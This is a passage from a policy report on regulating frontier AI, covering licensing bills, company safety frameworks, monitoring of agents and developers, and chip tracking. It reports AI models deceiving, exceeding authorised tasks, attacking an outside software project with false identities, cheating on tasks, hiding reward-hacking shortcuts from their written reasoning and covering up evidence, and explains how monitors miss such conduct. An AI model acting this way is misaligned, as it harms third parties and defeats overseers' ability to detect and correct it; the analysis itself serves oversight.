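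The baseline matters because auditors need a standard to judge a company against. Illinois will require annual compliance audits from 2028. If auditors check only whether a company followed its own plan, a company that follows a weak plan will pass. Auditors whom the developer chooses and pays also have a reason to be lenient. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, wants verifiers to compete and be held accountable for real-world outcomes, according to Capitol Releases. That works for harms frequent enough to reveal which verifiers are careless, but for extinction or a permanent loss of control there would be no track record to judge them by.

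Developers who need prior approval must wait while doubts remain, rather than proceed by default. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would require "extensive safety and controllability guarantees" before anyone develops the most capable systems. Developers of these systems would also face strict liability, so a victim would not have to prove fault. Developers of more limited systems could qualify for protection from this liability.

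ControlAI, the group Miotti worked for, proposes three kinds of licence in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. A developer would need a training licence for any run above 10^25 operations, and would have to submit plans for reducing risks and shutting the system down. Data centres capable of more than 10^17 operations a second, about 250 of the chips in the running example, would need a compute licence and would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are. A company building a product on a licensed model would need an application licence stating its purpose. Approval would be automatic for products much like those already licensed.

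ControlAI also wants a "robust safety case" for a model's dangerous capabilities, although the brief's sentence on this contains a stray negative that reverses its meaning. The brief gives no criteria for judging a safety case. This is a serious gap for the training licence, because a regulator could read a detailed plan and still have no basis for deciding whether it was good enough.

American legislators have proposed approval requirements before. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have required risk assessments and safeguards, subject to outside audit, before release. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed keeping advanced systems off the market until they met safety criteria in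 a programme run by the Department of Energy (Nextgov, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025).

### The federal proposals of late 2026

Three proposals now lead the debate in Congress, and none is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

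| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Main duty | Disclosure and audits, with no binding federal safety standards | Approval for each advanced model | Meeting safety standards that the government sets |
| Government's power | To block a dangerous model | To refuse permission to release | To block a release that looks unacceptably dangerous |
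| Who evaluates | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government staff inside the companies |

The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill written by Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan. To spare smaller firms, it based coverage on research and development spending, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development or deployment, and federal rules would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. Trahan's revision would override only weaker state laws. It would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when a developer uses AI to build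 its successors, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Obernolte has not signed on to the revision.

The MONITOR Act puts the heaviest burden on the developer at release. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect turn the Trump administration's existing practice into law. When the regulator is slow or unsure, a licensing law keeps the model off the market until someone approves it, whereas a power to block lets the developer go ahead unless someone intervenes.

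But approval at release does not cover a model that causes harm while still in the laboratory. The SAFE AI Act is stronger here because government evaluators would test models before both internal and external deployment. Whether this would have covered OpenAI's hacking tests depends on how the final text defines internal deployment, since a developer could call almost any early use a test. Staff placed inside the company should help, because they could see what it was running. Schiff called independent monitors inside companies one of the most promising suggestions in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), although the MONITOR Act relies on outside organisations for evaluation.

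The SAFE draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That closely describes Hugging Face's situation, and a victim would no longer have to rely on general negligence law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a different blueprint for federal rules, identifies liability as the hardest part to define and the part that would give the other duties consequences. Liability would still do little about harms that exceed the company's ability to pay.

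Timing is the SAFE draft's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately gain emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If training efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by more than 90 percent in those 18 months. Congress could shorten the gap by requiring developers to submit a safety case immediately, in whatever form they already use, while the regulator writes its standards. The first cases would be uneven, but evaluators would have something to examine.

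### What companies have done on their own

Until one of these proposals passes, American developers mostly decide for themselves how much proof is enough. OpenAI once advocated licensing for powerful models, but policy has since converged on published safety frameworks, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. These frameworks have sometimes changed how companies acted.

The clearest example is GPT-6.1 Astra, a model OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026 but shelved, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A voluntary test had kept a commercial product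 off the market, which is a point against sceptics of self-regulation. But OpenAI made the decision after it had built the model, and it set both the standard and the test.

Anthropic's case is harder to interpret. Its safety policy contains a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. On November 10, in an amended securities filing, the company declared that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. A precautionary policy should allow a company to act on a forecast, and Anthropic made the declaration days before it sold shares to the public, when bad news could have cost it money.

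Later that month, Amodei said that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if progress was unsatisfactory by January, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Smaller-scale research continued. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Their figure comes from a model of AI progress and could be far off, but pausing one large training run clearly does not stop a company's other research.

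Companies can also change their position quickly. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release. Six weeks later, Amodei was asking for mandatory risk assessments before training or internal deployment, government authority to block unsafe models, and independent evaluators with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). This later position is much closer to the SAFE draft, but the company could weaken its commitments just as quickly, and they don't bind its competitors.

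Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. This demand moves the companies from disclosure towards audits without a new law, but a later administration could drop it.

### Can anyone meet, or judge, such a standard?

Many critics object that a law requiring developers to prove existential risk is acceptably low demands the impossible, because nobody can quantify that risk. Supporters can point to nuclear power, where engineers estimate the chance of a serious core accident by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and backup generators. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of about one such accident per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, although no reactor has run for nearly that long. An AI developer could similarly estimate the chance of intermediate events, such as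 model weights leaving its facilities or an agent running unnoticed for a day, without estimating the chance of extinction.

The comparison is limited because engineers have long records of how pumps fail, and a pump does not search for a way around its safety valve. As the worked example showed, the numbers become unreliable when a model may be choosing when to misbehave. A regulator can reasonably demand strong evidence about network exits, theft and monitoring for today's agents. For a system that could outwit its testers, no existing method would produce a convincing case, so the requirement would amount to a ban, as it would under Miotti's plan. Lawmakers who want that result should ban such systems explicitly, so that the public can debate the ban.

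Waiting for better numbers is also risky. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he accepted that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. The practical compromise is to ask for evidence that developers can already produce and raise the standard as methods improve.

Licensing may also protect the largest companies from competition. If a safety case costs $10 million, it adds about 70 percent to the $14 million cost of renting chips for a run at ControlAI's threshold of 10^25 operations, but only 1 percent to the costs of a company that spends $1 billion. A large developer can pay for lawyers and auditors and withstand months of delay, and it may welcome rules that keep smaller rivals out.

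Lawmakers can reduce this effect by exempting firms below a level of spending or revenue. The Great American AI Act draft, for instance, covered only developers with more than $50 million in gross revenue. Any threshold based on size misses small firms with efficient methods, so exempt firms would still need a light duty to report large training runs. In its leaked draft, Anthropic, a leading company, asked for less regulation than Congress was considering, which is some evidence against the suspicion that incumbents want strict licensing.

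Licensing rules can also be used for aims other than safety. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would require federal approval before the release of high-risk systems. It would also require Congress to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, put union representatives on boards and bar AI companies from search and social media, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Some of these rules may have merit as competition or labour policy, but they would give firms more reasons to oppose licensing and let officials refuse a licence for reasons unrelated to a model's safety.

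A more immediate difficulty is that government may lack the expertise to judge a safety case. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would probably do this work. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that an approval requirement binds only as far as CAISI's capacity allows, and that the agency would need the staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. If five developers each released a major model every two months, CAISI would have 30 cases a year to review, many involving methods that only the developer fully understood.

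To build that capacity, ControlAI would fund its proposed regulator through fees on the companies, as the Food and Drug Administration does with drug makers. Private verifiers could supply more staff, but the Institute for Security and Technology notes that such an industry would have to start from scratch. It suggests that a government team could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers. A government team seems the better place to start, and evaluators working inside the companies would learn the methods on the job. Congress would need to fund these evaluators before requiring developers to get their approval. Otherwise CAISI would have to either delay every model or approve some that its staff didn't understand, and developers would press it to approve.

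## What could real-time monitoring of models and developers detect?

A safety case describes a system when it is approved, so the regulator needs a way to learn if an assumption later fails, such as the assumption that an agent cannot reach the internet. Monitoring can cover users, models or developers. (Monitoring chips requires different technology.) Screening users' requests can reveal people who want help with a weapon. Checking a model's actions and written reasoning can reveal an agent that exceeds its instructions. Examining a developer's internal work can reveal a jump in capability or a missing safeguard before anyone is harmed.

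### How an alarm reaches a regulator

The delays below are rough estimates for a well-run system, except where they refer to a law or a past incident.

| Object | Signal | Automated flag | Human review | Notice to a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' requests | Text of the request, history of the account | Under a second | Hours to days | Usually none |
| A model's actions and reasoning | Commands, network traffic, written reasoning | Seconds | Minutes with staff on duty; days to months in the 2026 incidents | Within 72 hours in New York, 15 days in California |
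| The developer's internal work | Training plans, test scores, interviews | Rarely any | Weeks to months | In the next periodic report, or at once from an inspector on site |

If a user asks a chatbot how to make a virus spread more easily between people, a program called a classifier scores the request and can block the answer before the user sees any of it. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google runs several kinds of classifier on the model. Some are language models instructed to judge the text, some check for fixed patterns, and some measure the model's internal numbers as it works. Google also looks for signs of deliberate misuse after release and acts against the accounts responsible. This is slower because one odd question proves little, so staff may need to see what else the account has asked. Regulators normally aren't told about blocked requests, because these don't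 count as incidents.

A patient user can evade this kind of screening by splitting a project into harmless-looking questions and spreading them over several accounts. The developer also cannot screen requests to an open-weight model that runs on somebody else's computer.

Agents leave more evidence because they issue commands, their traffic crosses a network the developer controls, and most current models write out their reasoning before they act. Google monitors both the actions and the reasoning, and sends any alarm to a dedicated response team.

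Developers have to choose whether to check each command before or after it runs. Checking first can prevent harm but slows the agent down. If an agent issues a command every 10 seconds and each check takes 2 seconds, the agent completes 7,200 commands a day instead of 8,640. Developers can avoid most of this delay by checking only risky commands beforehand, such as those that use a password or contact an outside computer, and checking the others afterwards.

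People have delayed detection much longer than software has. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that detection took at least several days in every case known by early August 2026. In one case, between July 25 and 28, agents targeted real people and organisations during hacking tests run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* praises AISI for publishing a 35-page report within a week of discovering the problem, but asks why it was running such tests without better live monitoring four days after OpenAI had disclosed its own breach.

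AISI then paused its riskiest hacking tests. By October 1 it had tightened internet access, redesigned the tests and added real-time monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A public body could therefore set up live monitoring of its own tests in about two months. AISI had only just resumed testing, so it was too early to tell how well the monitoring worked.

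Reporting laws allow far more time than any of these checks need. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to tell California about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. The EU's code of practice allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own weights out of the company, and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. An agent that runs one command every 10 seconds would run about 26,000 commands in 72 hours and 130,000 in 15 days. Operators of American nuclear plants must phone their regulator within one, four or eight hours, depending on the event.

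The AI reporting deadlines also start only when the developer learns of the incident. Anthropic took about seven months to notice its January incident and could still have reported it on time under any of these rules, so a shorter deadline would not have helped. The law would also have to require detection, for example by making developers monitor their internal agents and keep someone on duty to answer alarms. A regulator could test this by staging a harmless breach without warning and timing the response.

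Many governments have no dependable way to receive such reports. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed 24 countries in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) and found that fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. California may widen its definition of a reportable incident. In September, Governor Newsom ordered a review of proposals to include loss-of-control events like the Hugging Face breach, according to TheWrap.

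### Why a very accurate detector can still fail

Because dangerous actions are rare, most of even a good detector's alarms can be false. Suppose a developer's agents take a billion actions a day, 100 of which are dangerous, and a detector catches 99 percent of the dangerous actions and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. It would catch 99 dangerous actions a day but also raise about a million false alarms, so only about one alarm in 10,000 would be real. If each alarm took two minutes to review, the developer would need about 4,200 people working eight-hour shifts, and most of them would go for weeks without seeing a real one.

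One way to reduce false alarms is to have a larger, slower model check each one by looking at what the agent was doing before and after the flagged action. If this model kept 95 percent of the real alarms and 1 percent of the false ones, and a third check did equally well on those that remained, about 90 percent of the real alarms and 0.01 percent of the false ones would be left. Another way is to monitor fewer actions. If a million of the billion actions involve passwords or outside computers, and these include 80 of the 100 dangerous actions, the detector can ignore the rest, though it would miss the other 20 dangerous actions.

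| Design | Real alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check on all actions | 99 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two checks on all actions | 94 | 10,000 | 1 in 107 |
| Three checks on all actions | 89 | 100 | About 1 in 2 |
| One check on risky actions | 79 | 1,000 | 1 in 14 |
| Two checks on risky actions | 75 | 10 | About 9 in 10 |

With three checks on all actions, reviewers receive 189 alarms a day, and a staff of 24 could spend an hour on each. But the system misses 11 dangerous actions instead of one. Using two checks on only the risky actions leaves reviewers very little work but misses 25 dangerous actions, most of which the system never checked.

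These figures assume that the checks make mistakes independently. In practice, the same harmless work may trigger false alarms in all of them. If an engineer asks an agent to test the company's defences, the agent's activity will set off the detector, and the larger model may also classify it as an attack. If the second check removed only 90 percent of the false alarms, 100,000 would remain and the company would need over 400 reviewers.

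The calculation also treats every action as a separate event, but a real attack usually takes many steps, which can make it easier to detect. Suppose the billion actions belong to 20 million sessions of 50 actions each, and the detector flags only one in ten steps of an attack. If the company raises an alarm only after three flags in one session, it would catch about 89 percent of 50-step attacks. With 0.1 percent of harmless actions flagged, only about 380 harmless sessions a day would reach three flags by chance. But the third flag would come about halfway through an attack on average, so the agent would have had time to do damage. Harmless sessions like the engineer's would also collect flags much more often than they would by chance.

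Frequent misbehaviour is far easier to measure. The security company Gray Swan tests how often agents cheat when a task gives them the chance. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives rates of 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1 percent for two of Anthropic's models. If agents cheated in 1 percent of a million ordinary runs, the detector in the example would find 9,900 cases and raise 990 false alarms, so ten of every eleven alarms would be real. Agents may cheat less in ordinary use than in tests that give them the chance, but a regulator could still compare developers' cheating rates long before it had enough serious incidents to compare. Gray Swan argues that cheating when little is at stake points to larger problems when the stakes are higher. If so, cheating rates could serve as an early warning, but no one has shown how closely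 they track the risk of losing control.

### What a model's written reasoning reveals

An agent's reasoning can reveal a problem that its commands do not, because the same command may be part of ordinary work or of an attack. In AISI's most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked an open-source software project that it had mistaken for part of the test. It created several false identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept malicious code. Obsolete quotes the model's reasoning at length, and anyone reading it during the attack would have had ample warning. Early on, the model ruled out one method because it would cause real harm. It then went back and forth over whether it was in a simulation, concluded that "the consequences are genuine", and carried on. At one point, another model that was supposed to summarise this reasoning refused because the text described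 planning deception.

This source of evidence is fragile, though, and a developer can damage it by accident. The clearest example comes from a small training run at Google that was not part of any production model. Google penalized the model for reward hacking, which means finding a shortcut to a high score without doing the task properly, and the penalty accidentally affected what the model wrote in its reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent, while features of the model's solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly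 constant, so the penalty probably caused the change.

If the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start of training, a monitor that checked only its reasoning would find the 888 mentioned there and miss 112. If the 26 percent rise reflects an equal rise in shortcuts, the model would take 1,260 by the end, and the monitor would find 801 and miss 459. The monitor's count would fall by about 10 percent while shortcuts rose by 26 percent, so a regulator who saw only its reports would conclude that the model had improved.

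This was one small run involving cheating on training tasks, not attacks on other people's computers, but it matters for how lawmakers write a monitoring rule. If the law penalised a developer for each alarm, the easiest way to comply might be to train the model until the alarms stopped. Google says it avoids using its monitors' output as a training signal, for fear of losing the evidence. A regulator could make that practice compulsory and require developers to disclose any accidental exceptions. It could also require monitors that check commands and network traffic, which do not depend on how a model describes its actions.

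Monitoring is likely to become harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers have a poor understanding of how well they work. A developer's logs may also be unreliable if an agent can change them. The independent evaluator METR argued in October that developers should treat their monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure because AI systems had started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, according to its *Updates*.

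### People on site

For a regulator to learn that a company has rushed its tests, ignored a warning from its own staff or built a model much stronger than any it sells, someone has to read the company's documents and talk to its employees, because no classifier can detect these things.

The best-known example is in nuclear regulation. Since the late 1970s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed government inspectors full time at power reactors, usually at least two at each plant. The operator has to give these resident inspectors office space and the same access as its regular staff, and it may not warn employees that an inspector is coming. The inspectors watch tests, read maintenance records and follow up on faults, but they do not run the plant. The NRC normally moves them on within seven years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

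Even permanent inspectors can miss a serious fault. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The corrosion had taken years, and NRC inspectors were based at the plant for much of that time. Nuclear inspectors also have detailed technical limits to check a plant against, whereas an inspector at an AI company would see a great deal but often have no agreed standard for deciding whether it was acceptable.

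The closest equivalent in AI is METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, and held about 15 interviews.

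According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR learned of three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October. Outsiders could not have seen these models, and Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that its rate of progress had not changed much apart from one jump. With the internal models included, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, so even with full access the evaluators could not measure the speed-up precisely.

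METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August, the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company gave a central estimate just below two in a private version of that report and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. The public statement was defensible, but more reassuring than the private version.

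The public still cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and indicate which of them relied on redacted material. The redacted evidence included its analysis of bottlenecks, which are limits on data, computing power or new ideas that might slow progress. This analysis is important because bottlenecks would determine whether the acceleration continues. METR found no significant bottlenecks for the next 12 months, but it had changed its view several times as it received more detail and was not confident in the result. It acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

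Anthropic told METR that the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a "roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. This is a good reason to keep a training method out of a public report, but it does not justify keeping it from a regulator. Any company that wanted to hide bad news could also give the same reason.

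A more permanent arrangement began in October. Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. The company compared the arrangement to regulators placing permanent inspectors in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

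The comparison with bank inspectors makes the arrangement sound more independent than it is, since a bank cannot choose its inspectors or ask them to leave. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations, but AI companies give it access and computing credits, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes. An evaluator that needs a company's goodwill to do its work has a reason to soften its criticism. METR has still published unwelcome findings, so the problem may be greater for less established evaluators, or at companies that invite no outside evaluators.

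A legal right of entry would remove that dependence. California is considering a requirement that frontier developers host a designated verification organisation in their laboratories, and the SAFE AI Act would send in government staff. Either could combine METR's methods with powers like the NRC's, but would need enough staff. If a thorough study of one question at one company takes two and a half people eleven weeks, studying four such questions a year at each of five companies would take about 11 full-time evaluators. Daily supervision of security, tests and incidents would require more.

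### Privacy, secrets and surveillance

All monitoring gives people information they would not otherwise have. When a user's conversation is flagged by mistake, a stranger may read what an innocent person wrote about an illness, a lawsuit or a marriage. The checks that reduce false alarms therefore protect privacy as well as saving reviewers' time. A developer can also remove names before review, delete unflagged conversations quickly and record every employee who opens a conversation. Developers can study broad trends without anyone reading individual conversations. Anthropic's Clio, described in 2024, uses a model to summarise conversations, groups the summaries by topic and hides any group with too few users. It can show that questions about a certain virus are increasing, but it cannot identify an individual customer who is dangerous.

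Companies worry more about trade secrets. Reuters reported that before Anthropic agreed terms with METR, it sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that OpenAI did too. Facts that are valuable to competitors are often also needed to judge a model's risks, so neither side can simply leave them out. Anthropic now offers evaluators three levels of access. At the lowest, they investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. At the higher two, they can publish without approval and publicly challenge redactions, as long as they don't reveal what was removed. A law could go further by giving the regulator the unredacted version under a duty of confidentiality and letting an independent official settle disputes over what the public may see.

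A central data feed would create a security risk. If five developers sent their agents' logs to one agency, anyone who broke into the agency's systems could obtain unpublished software flaws, customers' files and details of how each company trains its models. Attackers have already targeted evaluators. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

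The safer design leaves the logs with the developer and lets inspectors read them there. The developer could also send the regulator a cryptographic hash of each day's logs, which is a short code, often 32 bytes, calculated from the whole file. Changing a single character produces a different hash, so an inspector who recalculates it will notice if an employee or an agent has altered the logs since. The hash reveals almost nothing about the logs' contents. But it can't show that the logs were complete when the developer made it, so inspectors would still have to compare them with other records, such as network traffic.

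Government access to users' requests raises a different objection. A system built to find people making weapons could also show who has asked about organising a protest, getting an abortion or investigating a minister. A later government could widen the list of suspicious subjects without building a new system. People who expect officials to see their questions may also stop asking lawful ones, which would be a loss even if nobody misused the data.

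Supporters of monitoring can answer that developers already screen requests, and that banks have long had to report suspicious transactions. But critics can point to banking too. American banks, casinos and other financial businesses filed about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, partly because firms risk punishment for failing to report but rarely for reporting too much. AI companies with the same incentives would send the government huge numbers of innocent conversations.

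Lawmakers can limit this by listing a few specific hazards in the statute, requiring a warrant before officials see a named user's conversations, and publishing how often officials ask for them. They can also avoid monitoring most users. The incidents that Transformer reviewed all began in tests of hacking ability, not in a customer's chat, so a regulator worried about loss of control could start with live monitoring of agents inside AI companies and testing bodies, where the logs contain little or no private speech. Stopping a user who wants to build a biological weapon requires someone to screen requests, but the developer can do that and contact the authorities only when its own reviewers find a credible threat.

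## Can the chips themselves be monitored?

Inspectors can watch agents and interview staff only at developers the regulator knows about. A company that trained a model in secret would still need chips, which are much harder to hide or copy than software.

Few companies can make AI chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, and TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors in them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. These figures come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work on superintelligence. China has a smaller supply chain of its own, which complicates monitoring.

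Large clusters are also conspicuous. The 30,000 chips in the running example are each about as fast as Nvidia's H100, which draws about 700 watts. With cooling and networking, the cluster would need around 40 megawatts, which is more electricity than 30,000 American homes use. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect that one with fewer than 100 would be really difficult to find.

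Regulators could monitor chips in six main ways.

| Method | Status | What it reveals about a lawful user | How to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales register | Partial, in US export law | Who owns how many chips | Resell through a shell company |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | In US export law since November 2026 | Identity, owners and amount rented | Use a front company or many small rentals |
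| Location verification | Demonstrated on H100s | The region a chip is in | Steal the chip's secret key, or disconnect it |
| Workload classification | Research stage | Whether chips are training or running a model | Disguise training as inference |
| Tamper-resistant hardware | Basic features on sale, stronger designs unbuilt | Anything from a pass-or-fail result to a full log | Exploit a flaw or a hidden backdoor |
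| Inspections | Routine at nuclear sites, not at data centres | Potentially everything on site | Hide the site |

### Owners and renters

A full register would record every chip's serial number, buyer and later owners. The United States has begun a partial one. Under an export rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt, but the supplier must report the product, quantity and end users of those shipments every month, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

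A register fails when owners lie about resales. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald says smugglers usually use a shell company that imports chips legally into a third country, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. A single shipment can contain 10,000 chips. The Financial Times traced $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips that reached China within three months. At about $31,000 each, that sum would buy about 32,000 H100s, slightly more than the cluster in the example contains, though the chips probably went to many buyers. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

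National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Chinese companies could not buy the most advanced chips but apparently also had a simpler option, which was to rent them in data centres in Southeast Asia. The November rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) targets these rentals. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will give companies based in China, or in about 20 other listed countries, access to more computing power than that of about 750 H100s.

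According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, so a supplier cannot protect itself by not asking. If a data centre will not say who its customers are, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the one notable exception is for systems that only recommend products or content.

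The limit is low enough to catch any single rental that matters for frontier training. At the speed assumed in the example, 750 chips would need more than ten years to complete 10^26 operations. But a customer could rent 700 chips from each of ten operators. The rule adds together data centres that pool their work, but each operator may not know about the other nine. Finding such a customer would require a central list of large rentals, which the rule does not create.

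The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS now says the rentals have been illegal since 2023, but it previously advised that export law did not cover renting out computing power, and it supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it authority over such rentals. Congress has not passed the bill, and WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority for every part of the rule.

These controls are meant to slow China, and they don't limit an American company with 100,000 chips in the United States. The November rule also repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which nobody had enforced but included controls on exporting model weights. Still, data centres and their suppliers now have to find out who is using large numbers of chips, and a safety regulator would need the same records.

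### Location

A trusted server at a known location can check where a chip is by sending it a signal and timing the reply, which carries a cryptographic proof of the chip's identity. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. The round trip between a server in Kuala Lumpur and a chip smuggled to Shenzhen, some 2,500 kilometres away, would take at least 25 milliseconds, and the smuggler could add to that delay but not reduce it.

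The method reveals nothing about what the chip is computing, so lawful users lose little privacy. Its weak point is the secret key that proves the chip's identity. Someone who extracted the key could set up a small device in Malaysia to respond in place of a chip in China. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip, and the authorities would then learn that it was missing but not where it was. One remedy is to make chips stop working unless they regularly prove their location, though a network fault might then disable their owners' computers.

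The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location verification for advanced chips, though it doesn't specify a method, and would make manufacturers report signs of diversion. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), the related AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more control over chip exports, and the Match Act would compel allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on December 3 the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to attach all three to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century, so all three will probably become law, but they had not by early December.

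### Activity

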